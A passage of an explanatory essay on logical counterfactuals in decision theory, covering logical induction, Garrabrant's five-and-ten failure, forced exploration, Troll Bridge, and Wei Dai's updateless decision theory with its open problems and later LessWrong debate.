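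The 2016 paper contains an algorithm that produces such prices and proofs that they behave sensibly in many ways. If no fast method predicts the late digits of pi, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. In an example from MIRI's announcement, a brilliant mathematician keeps producing true conjectures that are hard to prove, and a logical inductor learns to price new ones highly long before it could check them. A logical inductor also develops accurate beliefs about its own beliefs, which is useful for an agent that has to reason about itself. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and most of the guarantees apply only in the long run, but earlier theories of logical uncertainty had not achieved all this at once.

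### What it does for FDT

Schwarz and MacAskill had objected that no probability function can represent the beliefs FDT requires, because an agent who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must also be certain of what her decision function outputs. Demski told MacAskill that logical induction substantially answers this objection. A logical inductor can assign probability 1 to the axioms but only 40% to one of their consequences, because nobody has proved it yet. Schwarz's inference from certainty about the axioms to certainty about the function's output therefore fails.

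This is a good answer for an agent that is still deliberating. But once the agent proves that its function outputs "one-box", the probability it assigns to "my function outputs two-box" falls to zero, and probabilities conditional on two-boxing are undefined or unreliable again. Demski added that answering the objection doesn't define the logical counterfactual. He wrote that logical induction had so far produced only something closer to EDT's conditional probabilities, adapted to reasoners who are uncertain about logic.

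In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 things that one might want from a theory of logical uncertainty and claimed to have achieved the first 12. The sixteenth is to give reasonable answers about what would follow if something impossible were true, such as Fermat's Last Theorem being false. There is some reason to expect a logical inductor to give such answers while a theorem is still unproved, but they had no guarantee of this and wrote that "significant work remains to be done".

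In MIRI's announcement, Soares said he was "cautiously optimistic" that logical inductors would improve understanding of counterfactual reasoning. The FDT paper mentioned the hope of replacing its graph with conditional probabilities, but Garrabrant's post had already shown what can go wrong when an agent conditions on its own action.

### Bets on actions that never happen

Every day, Garrabrant's agent chooses between taking $5 and taking $10, and it keeps what it takes. It uses a logical inductor to estimate its expected payoff given each choice. It takes the $5 if that choice has the higher expected payoff, and the $10 otherwise. One would expect it to learn to take the $10.

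Garrabrant constructed a logical inductor with which the agent never takes the $10. The agent's expected payoffs for taking the $5 and for taking the $10 are in effect the prices of two conditional contracts. Each contract pays whatever the agent collects that day if the agent takes the action it names, and is refunded otherwise. Suppose that one trader starts with most of the money in the market and uses it to hold the price of the $5 contract at $5 and the price of the $10 contract at $0.

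1. The agent compares $5 with $0 and takes the $5.
2. The $5 contract pays $5, which is what it cost, so the rich trader loses nothing on it.
3. The $10 contract is void, so the rich trader loses nothing on that either.
4. The rich trader has as much money as before and does the same thing the next day.

A poorer trader may value the $10 contract correctly, at $10. But it has too little money to move the price much, and it earns nothing by being right because the contract never pays. After 1,000 days the agent has collected $5,000 instead of $10,000, and its estimate of what it would get by taking the $10 is as wrong as it was on the first day. The market still meets the definition of a logical inductor because no trader can profit from an error about something that never happens.

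The error becomes even easier to maintain as the agent grows more confident that it will take the $5. Suppose that a share in "the agent takes the $10" and a share in "the agent takes the $10 and receives $10" have each fallen to a millionth of a dollar. The conditional probability of receiving $10 is the second price divided by the first, which is 100%. A trader can change this to 0% by pushing the second price down to zero, a move of only a ten-thousandth of a cent. *Counterfactual Induction* cites how little money this takes as a reason to replace conditional probability with a measure based on the length of proofs, which requires something more general than a probability distribution.

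Garrabrant regards the spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem as another form of the same trouble. In both cases, a false belief about an action keeps the agent from taking it, so nothing ever corrects the belief.

His example is a worst case, since it needs a rich trader with perverse habits. His colleague Sam Eisenstat defended using a worst case in the comments because logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely. Eisenstat also pointed out that making the inductor give probability 1 to whatever someone has already proved would fix this example, because there is an easy proof that taking the $10 yields $10. But logical inductors are meant to handle decisions where the agent can't find such a proof and has to generalise from experience.

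People can also have absurd beliefs about actions they don't take. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who knows she will take the $10 and asks what would be true if she took the $5. She might conclude that she would have to be blind. This belief is harmless because she still thinks taking the $5 would be worse. The agent in Garrabrant's example instead has an absurd belief about the better option.

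They also reject the idea that a little uncertainty would solve the problem. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the choice between $5 and $10 can still reason its way to the $5 within that 95%. A commenter on Garrabrant's post proposed more specifically that the market always assign each action at least a small probability. Eisenstat replied that the rich trader would still lose nothing, because a contract pays only if the agent takes the action.

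### Forced exploration

The obvious remedy is to make the agent take every action occasionally. The agent immediately takes any action to which the inductor assigns a probability below a small threshold, such as 1%. This rule is a probabilistic version of "playing chicken with the universe."

The rule solves the original problem. On about one day in 100, the agent takes the $10, and the contract that the rich trader had been selling for nothing pays $10. The rich trader gradually loses its money, the price of the contract rises towards $10, and the agent learns to take the $10 on about 99 days in 100. It then collects an average of $9.95 a day (0.99 × $10 + 0.01 × $5).

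One drawback is that some actions are too dangerous to try. If one option at each decision is a button that would destroy the world, an agent that presses it 1% of the time has a 63% chance of pressing it within 100 decisions.

Garrabrant thought the larger problem was that taking an action at random can have different results from taking it deliberately. He changed the game so that the agent also receives $100 times the probability the inductor assigned to the agent taking the $5. This is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor knows exactly as much as the agent. With 1% exploration, the payoffs are roughly as follows.

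| The agent's habit | Payoff on a day when it takes the $5 | Payoff on a day when it takes the $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Usually takes the $5 | $5 + $99 = $104 | $10 + $99 = $109 |
| Usually takes the $10 | $5 + $1 = $6 | $10 + $1 = $11 |

Whatever its habit, the agent finds that it earns $5 more on days when it takes the $10. It therefore learns to take the $10 and collects about $11 a day, although an agent with the other habit would collect about $104. The agent can't discover this by experimenting, because the prediction doesn't depend on whether it is exploring that day.

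The exploring agent has in effect learned to reason like a CDT agent, which treats the prediction as fixed. Garrabrant notes that it would also learn to defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar ability who is trying to imitate it. Probabilities learned from random exploration leave out the correlation between the agent's habit and the prediction, which FDT needs, while ordinary conditional probability includes correlations that FDT should ignore.

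A much stronger predictor, who could foresee the exploration itself, would remove this difficulty. When the agent explored by taking the $5, she would expect it and pay the bonus, and the agent would learn that taking the $5 is better. So forced exploration can teach an agent to one-box against some predictors, but the agent learns the wrong choice when the predictor foresees only what it usually does.

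In a more everyday example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent that explores is applying for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. If the agent steals only as a rare random experiment, the interviewer may not foresee it, or may not think a single lapse worth punishing. The agent could then learn that stealing is worthwhile. But if its policy were to steal, the interviewer would see that it was untrustworthy. They write that an agent that explores still gets some cases wrong, but that without exploration there seems to be "no guarantee of learning realistic counterfactuals at all".

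They also say that the right answers look so easy to people thinking about these problems because we are looking from outside. When we describe a problem and then consider putting different agents into it, we have already separated the agent from the rest of the world, "which is most of the work!" Whoever draws FDT's dependency graph also works from outside, but the agent has no comparable view of its own situation.

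For predictors that aren't exact copies of the agent, Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent's control over another process should fall sharply as the two become less alike. They ask, "But how does this work?" and leave the question open.

### Facts the agent has already worked out

Garrabrant's second obstacle arises even for an agent whose predictor has perfect counterfactuals. In his example, the agent knows whether a bit is 0 or 1, while the predictor assigns equal probability to each. The agent again takes $5 or $10. If the bit is 1, the agent also receives $100 multiplied by the predictor's estimate of the probability that the agent would have taken the $5 if the bit had been 0.

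An agent that knows the bit is 0 has no reason to take the $5, since there is no bonus to earn. If it knows the bit is 1, it cannot influence what it would have done if the bit had been 0. It therefore always takes the $10. A better policy is to take the $5 when the bit is 0 and the $10 when it is 1, which yields $5 half the time and $110 the other half, for an average of $57.50 instead of $10.

UDT recommends the better policy because it evaluates policies using the beliefs the agent had before it learned the bit. FDT uses a similar idea to recommend leaving the $1,000 behind in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Evaluating policies this way is straightforward if the agent starts with probabilities for everything it might observe and can go back to them. Garrabrant reports that a logical inductor's beliefs don't have this form, and that nobody knew how to combine UDT's method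 with logical uncertainty. Demski and Garrabrant add that a realistic agent will think of possibilities that hadn't occurred to it before, so it couldn't have made all its decisions in advance.

This affects agents even when nobody is predicting them with a computer. Garrabrant compares it to keeping a secret. Someone who wants to be able to hide a secret later may have to act guarded now, when she has nothing to hide. He says poker is all about this.

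### Demski's proposal of 2021

Demski became more optimistic. He wrote *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* in 2021, before MIRI ended its agent foundations programme. In it, he said that for about a year he had felt the problem was "mostly settled", provided some mathematics worked out. He thought the research he suggested had a high chance of basically solving it, including logical counterfactuals. But he also called the essay a brain-dump and wrote that he had "not yet concretely constructed any way out".

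His proposal starts with the argument that an agent's counterfactual expectations should equal its conditional expectations. If they differ, he claims, someone can offer the agent a series of bets on which it is certain to lose money. On this view, EDT has the right counterfactuals, which would be awkward for Yudkowsky and Soares.

Demski's reason for not simply adopting EDT was a case called Troll Bridge. Crossing a bridge safely is worth 10, staying behind is worth 0, and being on the bridge when a troll blows it up is worth −10. The troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as forced exploration. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion. Then it would expect crossing to be bad and would cross only because of the exploration rule, so the troll would blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing leads to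 an explosion, and it never crosses. Yet it would have been safe if it had crossed simply because it wanted to reach the other side.

Demski's solution is to give the agent counterfactual expectations that match its conditional expectations in practice but aren't calculated from them. When the agent supposes it has proved that crossing is bad, its conditional expectation for crossing falls, but its counterfactual expectation can stay at 10. It would then still cross for a good reason, so the troll would leave the bridge alone and the proof would fail. Without such a proof, the two expectations never actually differ.

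The hard part is making the agent learn the right counterfactuals. Demski considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the small box holds $1 and the large box holds $10 if a perfect predictor expects one-boxing. Suppose the agent thinks it 50% likely that it will one-box. On the "physical" hypothesis, which treats the prediction as fixed, one-boxing is worth $5 on average and two-boxing $6. On the "logical" hypothesis, one-boxing is worth $10 and two-boxing $1. The agent takes one box and finds $10, as the logical hypothesis implied.

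This looks like evidence for the logical hypothesis, but a supporter of the physical hypothesis can say that the large box was full, so two-boxing would have yielded $11. If bets about the untaken action stand, the market's prices may move to $11, and traders who bet on $1 lose their money. So the agent may never learn to prefer one-boxing, however often it plays.

Demski therefore wanted bets that are void when the agent takes a different action. Traders who accept the physical hypothesis would then lose money on the action the agent really takes, while those who accept the logical one would not. But void bets also protected the rich trader in Garrabrant's example, and Demski thought the agent would most likely still need something like the chicken rule. He believed someone had once worked out a suitable kind of bet for logical inductors, though he, Garrabrant and Eisenstat hadn't been able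 to reconstruct it quickly. He suspected that even that version would not have avoided the trouble with proofs.

Demski also divided the open problems of decision theory into three groups: counterfactuals, logical updatelessness (the difficulty in Garrabrant's example of the known bit) and reasoning among several agents. His proposal addressed only counterfactuals. He put the ordinary Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus in that group, but put XOR blackmail, the transparent version of Newcomb's problem and the traveller in the desert under logical updatelessness. FDT's supporters had said that their theory gets all three of these right, but in 2021 Demski thought they would remain unsolved even if his account of counterfactuals succeeded.

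## Wei Dai's verdict on the same gap in updateless decision theory

Logical updatelessness takes its name from UDT, which Wei Dai proposed eight years before the FDT paper. Like an FDT agent, a UDT agent has to know what would follow from an output it doesn't choose, and Dai wrote from the start that he had no account of this. In 2023, he was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track.

### A world made of programs

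In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Dai asks readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, a program called S. S has its own source code and a string X, which records everything it remembers and observes, and it must output a string Y.

Dai treats the physical world as a program too, one that runs S somewhere inside it. The AI may not know which program the world is, so it has a list of candidates and a utility function U, which says how good it would be for those programs to run in one way or another. For each possible output, S estimates how the programs would run if it returned that output on input X. It then chooses as follows:

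S(X) = the output Y that maximises the sum, over all histories E, of P_Y(E) × U(E)

A history E describes how every program on the list runs, and P_Y(E) is the probability of that history if S returns Y.

The AI uses X only to settle which output it is choosing. It doesn't use X to rule out candidate worlds and raise the probability of the rest, as an ordinary Bayesian would. Dai's first example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov had introduced that March, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. A predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it asks the AI for $100. On tails, it pays the AI $10,000 if it predicts that the AI would have paid the $100 on heads.

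An AI that sees heads and updates on it will keep its $100, because it can no longer win the $10,000. A UDT agent still gives the tails history half the weight. If choosing to pay makes a favourable prediction more likely by an amount d, paying gains 0.5 × d × $10,000 and costs 0.5 × $100, so the AI pays if d is greater than 0.01. Dai writes that the AI has to examine the predictor's program and work out how accurate it is to find d.

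### The mathematical intuition subroutine

The probabilities P_Y come from a component that Dai calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine". Before he states the rule, he explains that nobody knows how to handle uncertainty about mathematics, so he will assume that the AI can "somehow" form beliefs about the likely consequences of its choices. He also calls the use of expected utility for this kind of uncertainty a "temporary placeholder", and he lists how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs as another open problem.

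The twin prisoner's dilemma shows when the AI needs the subroutine. The world program runs S on X twice, once for each player, and pays them. If S returns "cooperate", both players cooperate and the AI gets $1,000,000. If S returns "defect", it gets $1,000. The AI can find this out by following the program line by line. Dai also allows for a twin that runs a different program, S′, whose output always matches that of S. The AI then has to establish that S and S′ are equivalent, which may be hard, but the question has a definite answer.

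Now suppose the opponent's program only resembles S. Let q be the probability that the opponent cooperates if S returns "cooperate", and r the probability that it cooperates if S returns "defect". With the usual payoffs, cooperating is worth q × $1,000,000 and defecting is worth r × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so the AI should cooperate only if q − r exceeds 0.001. To apply this rule, the AI needs the subroutine to supply both q and r.

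Even with an exact twin, the subroutine must not be able to prove which output S returns. If it could, assuming the other output would create a contradiction, from which it could derive any payoff. Dai therefore needs a subroutine that predicts other programs well but has not yet worked out what S will do.

Slepnev's proof-searching agents were attempts to replace UDT's mathematical intuition with something definite. The LessWrong wiki entry *Ambient Decision Theory* lists Slepnev's posts under a variant of UDT that uses first-order logic instead. The logic made the theory precise enough for people to discover spurious proofs.

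In the comments on the 2009 post, Dai and Yudkowsky disagreed about the missing numbers. Dai imagined two people, both at least as skilled as Yudkowsky, who each design an AI. The AIs then play a single prisoner's dilemma without seeing each other's source code. Dai thought the designers' decisions were independent, so each should build an AI that defects. Yudkowsky replied that the decisions were only physically independent: "Logically, they are extremely dependent." He reasoned that both designers were working out the smart thing to do in the same situation.

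In effect, Dai put q − r near zero and Yudkowsky put it well above 0.001. Dai later granted that two such people might cooperate, though he still thought it unlikely. Neither had a way to calculate q − r.

### Conditioning and intervening

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, restates the theory formally. In the revised version that Dai posted in 2010, the agent chooses a whole policy f, which assigns an output to every possible input. The value of a policy is

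EU(f) = the sum, over all histories E, of M(f, E) × U(E)

Here M is the mathematical intuition function. McAllister takes it as given, just as the dependency graph is a given in the official formula for FDT. Someone who has M can calculate what UDT recommends, as someone with the graph can for FDT.

M would have to do more than the graph, however. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a new graph for each problem, using their own judgment about what depends on what, whereas M is a single function that has to find the dependencies in every problem itself, from the source code. That makes M closer to the "true" operation that Yudkowsky and Soares wanted but couldn't define.

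In 2009, Dai didn't specify what kind of supposition P_Y involves. He has since said that the theories differ in whether they use logical conditionals or logical counterfactuals, and that Yudkowsky prefers counterfactuals. With a logical conditional, the agent asks what else is probably true if S returns Y, as a mathematician might ask about an unproved conjecture. An FDT agent intervenes instead, so that only the facts downstream of its output change.

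Even with conditioning, a UDT agent that knows its own source code can mostly avoid EDT's trouble with lesions and genes. Suppose a coin toss in the world program decides who has a gene, and the gene affects which program a person runs. The agent already knows that it runs S, so learning what S returns, which is a mathematical fact, gives it no further evidence about how the coin landed. It can therefore smoke, or take both boxes from a predictor who checks only for the gene.

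The problem recurs when the lesion is a mathematical fact. Suppose an agent will get a disease if some remote digit of pi is even. Its program happens to use the same digit, so it is 80% likely to smoke if the digit is even and 20% likely if it is odd. Smoking is worth $100 and the disease costs $1,000. If the agent conditions on smoking, the digit is 80% likely to be even, so smoking is worth $100 − $800 = −$700. If it conditions on abstaining, the digit is 20% likely to be even, so abstaining is worth −$200, and the agent abstains. If it instead intervenes on its output and holds the probability of an even digit at 50%, smoking is worth −$400 and abstaining −$500, so it smokes.

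The agent can't change pi, so intervening seems to give the better answer here. But it does so only because someone has decided that the digit comes before the output. In the twin case, a mathematical fact about a shared program determines both players' moves, and FDT's supporters want both moves to change. Conditioning doesn't require anyone to decide which mathematical facts come first, but it treats the digit and the twin the same way.

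UDT's formula therefore has a blank in the same place as FDT's, but different things would fill it. A theory of logical uncertainty could in principle give UDT all the conditional probabilities it uses, whereas FDT would still need the directions of the arrows in its graph. Such a theory, logical induction, has existed since 2016. But a well-defined subroutine can still lead to terrible choices. Garrabrant's agent chose by conditional expectations from a logical inductor, and it took $5 every day instead of $10.

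### Dai's list of open problems

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, published on LessWrong in September 2023, Dai suggested that MIRI had "perhaps mispositioned" FDT, which he called its variant of UDT, "as a clear advancement in decision theory". He thought MIRI might have interested more academic philosophers by arguing that this line of thought makes decision theory more puzzling than anyone had realised. He wrote that philosophers used to have one major open problem, Newcomb's problem or the choice between EDT and CDT, and "now we have a whole bunch more".

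Dai listed seven questions. One is how to define logical conditionals or counterfactuals, and whether an agent that uses those definitions will make reasonable decisions. Dai prefers conditionals, but he applied this question to them too.

Another question is how people could follow the theory at all. UDT assumes that an agent has its source code and inputs as strings of symbols, which makes the correlation between its decision and someone else's a well-defined mathematical problem, but humans have neither. Dai returned to this in a comment on *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, a running LessWrong thread. He wrote that an AI that knows its source code could potentially define the consequences of an action as whatever follows logically from "S outputs X". But he couldn't see how to apply this to humans, so he had become somewhat suspicious of the idea that an agent should think of itself as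 an algorithm.

Another problem is commitment races, in which each agent rushes to commit before the others so that they have to give way. An agent that thinks less may count as having committed earlier, which could reward it for not thinking. Dai grouped this problem with the difficulty of making agents logically updateless.

He also asked how UDT should handle people who care about themselves in particular, since its utility function covers only how the world goes. He worried that UDT might merely sidestep disputes about how to reason when there are several copies of oneself, because it turns them into disputes about preferences. He added that game theory is generally more confusing for UDT agents than for CDT agents.

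The remaining problem threatens the argument that agents who follow such theories get more of what they want. Imagine a large population in which 99% of agents follow UDT, 1% follow CDT, and nobody can tell who is who. Random pairs play the prisoner's dilemma once, with the payoffs used above. If the UDT agents cooperate, each expects $990,000 while each CDT agent expects $991,000, so a CDT agent has no reason to want to become a UDT agent.

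Dai had made much the same point in 2009. He wrote that if everyone else cooperated, a player with a brain lesion that made him defect but didn't make him any worse at building AIs would "take everyone else's lunch money".

Dai wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had definitively solved any of the seven problems, and that most were "wide open". He had largely stopped working on decision theory and turned to metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophical problems get solved.

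### Replies to the 2023 post

In a comment under his own post, Dai wrote that his criticism of MIRI was probably unfair, because MIRI had sent him drafts to review and he didn't think he had objected to how they presented the theory. He added that UDT had looked more like a clear advance in the early days. It seemed to solve Newcomb's problem, cooperation with a twin, counterfactual mugging and reasoning about copies all at once, and nobody yet knew that the open problems would stay open for so long.

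This is good evidence that the framing seemed reasonable in 2017 to someone who knew the problems well, though it doesn't show that it was right. Dai did not change his assessment of the theory.

Another reader still considered UDT a clear advance. The reader wrote that it raises many puzzles and is hard to formalise, but that its basic intuition is more satisfying than CDT or EDT. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents called infra-Bayesianism, similarly thought that none of the old formal versions of UDT was correct, but that the intuition behind it, and its recommendations in many cases, were largely justified. Both readers defend UDT's verdicts and its criterion while accepting that the theory is incomplete.

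Kosoy also claimed that all seven problems reduce to two questions in her own research. When Dai asked for details about the population with a few CDT agents, she found that some of her earlier claims were wrong and revised her answer: similar agents of the kind she studies would cooperate, while sufficiently different ones might not. Dai found this plausible if the mathematics worked out, but he wasn't persuaded that the problems were close to being solved. In his experience, an approach that seems close to the answer usually runs into new difficulties.

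Several readers discussed how alike two agents have to be to cooperate. One imagined that 99% of the UDT agents sit in blue rooms and 1% in red rooms. The agents in red rooms might reason that they are an identifiable minority and can safely defect, even though everyone runs the same theory. The reader also wondered what would happen if every agent had its own serial number. Dai said the general hope was that UDT agents would cooperate despite even large differences in their source code, since otherwise their cooperation would have few practical implications. It was only a hope because whether small differences break the link between agents depends on the mathematical intuition subroutine.

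A commenter pointed out that humans already reason this way. They tell each other to vote, or not to litter, because of what would happen if everyone did otherwise, and they do so without reading any source code. Someone who knows that two people have similar origins can reasonably expect their decisions to be linked to some degree. That seems right, but whether cooperating is worthwhile depends on how strong the link is, and knowing that two people share an origin isn't enough to determine that.

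Only a few replies directly addressed the definition of logical counterfactuals. One reader recommended Jessica Taylor's work on modelling decisions in linear logic, a formal system in which using a premise uses it up. Taylor answered that she still endorsed that work but that an alternative she had proposed elsewhere worked less well than she had thought.

### A digit that the agent can calculate

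Martín Soto replied that he and Demski had spent several months trying to formalise logical updatelessness. They were building UDT algorithms from logical inductors and had run into some of the problems on Dai's list, including the choice between conditionals and counterfactuals.

A version of counterfactual mugging shows why this matters for Dai's subroutine. It replaces the coin with a digit of pi that neither the AI nor the predictor has calculated. If the digit is odd, the predictor asks for $100. If it is even, the predictor pays $10,000 to an AI that would have handed over the $100. Before anyone calculates the digit, a policy of paying an accurate predictor is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. But if the subroutine works out that the digit is odd, it gives the even case probability zero, and the AI refuses to pay.

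The subroutine therefore has to ignore the digit but still use enough mathematics to analyze the predictor. Dai has written that the original versions of UDT don't do this, and that a later version, UDT 2, was an attempt to fix the problem "in a not very satisfying way".

Demski proposed a workaround in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. The agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses its early beliefs to choose a policy, which determines how the agent will use whatever the inductor learns later. If the inductor hasn't yet worked out the digit, the agent will choose to pay. But if the inductor stops too early, it won't have learned how the predictor works either, and the right stopping point differs from problem to problem. Demski didn't expect the method to yield the insights that a real solution would.

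*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* offers a different substitute, but it takes a logical counterfactual as given. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* attributes its failure to the agent being uncertain about which logical theory it was in, when it should have been uncertain about the results of computations.

The predictor has its own difficulty, the one described in Soto's 2023 draft, *Logically Updateless Decision-Making*. Soto found no principled way to identify, and so to falsify, the part of the agent's thinking that calculates the digit.

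Readers discussed this problem in 2026 in the comments on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*. The post's author suggested that the agent only needs to imagine a possible world in which it has miscalculated the digit, not an impossible one. A commenter objected that an agent whose reasoning has gone wrong is a poor guide to what a sound agent would do. The author replied that some part of the computation obviously does work out the digit, so singling out that part must be meaningful, but later withdrew some of the wording.

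This answer works for a program with one clearly labelled routine for computing digits of pi. It is much less convincing for an agent that can check the digit by several methods, because the predictor would have to falsify each of them, along with any other arithmetic that would expose the error.

The same commenter thought that even a complete theory of logical counterfactuals would produce only a "Self-FDT", which reliably cooperates with exact copies of itself. Cooperation with anyone else would also require a theory of when two algorithms are similar enough.

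The post quotes Garrabrant, who defended the FDT paper differently. He saw it mainly as a "not-fully-formal attempt" to persuade decision theorists to identify with their algorithms instead of their bodies. The missing definition matters less if the paper is judged by that aim. The post's author replied that this is a claim about metaphysics, and that the paper never mentions it.

Dai wrote that ignoring which way a coin landed makes sense to someone who thinks all possible worlds exist, since the tails world is then as real as the heads world. But it seems to make no sense to say that impossible worlds exist too, so he found it unclear what could justify ignoring a digit of pi.

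He also wrote that he knew of no strong argument for preferring FDT to UDT. He attributed FDT's greater prominence mainly to its publication in an academic paper and to Yudkowsky's preference for it. He hadn't objected at the time because he expected fairly rapid progress, which would have meant that it hardly mattered which version got published. He wrote that progress was now "significantly stalled".
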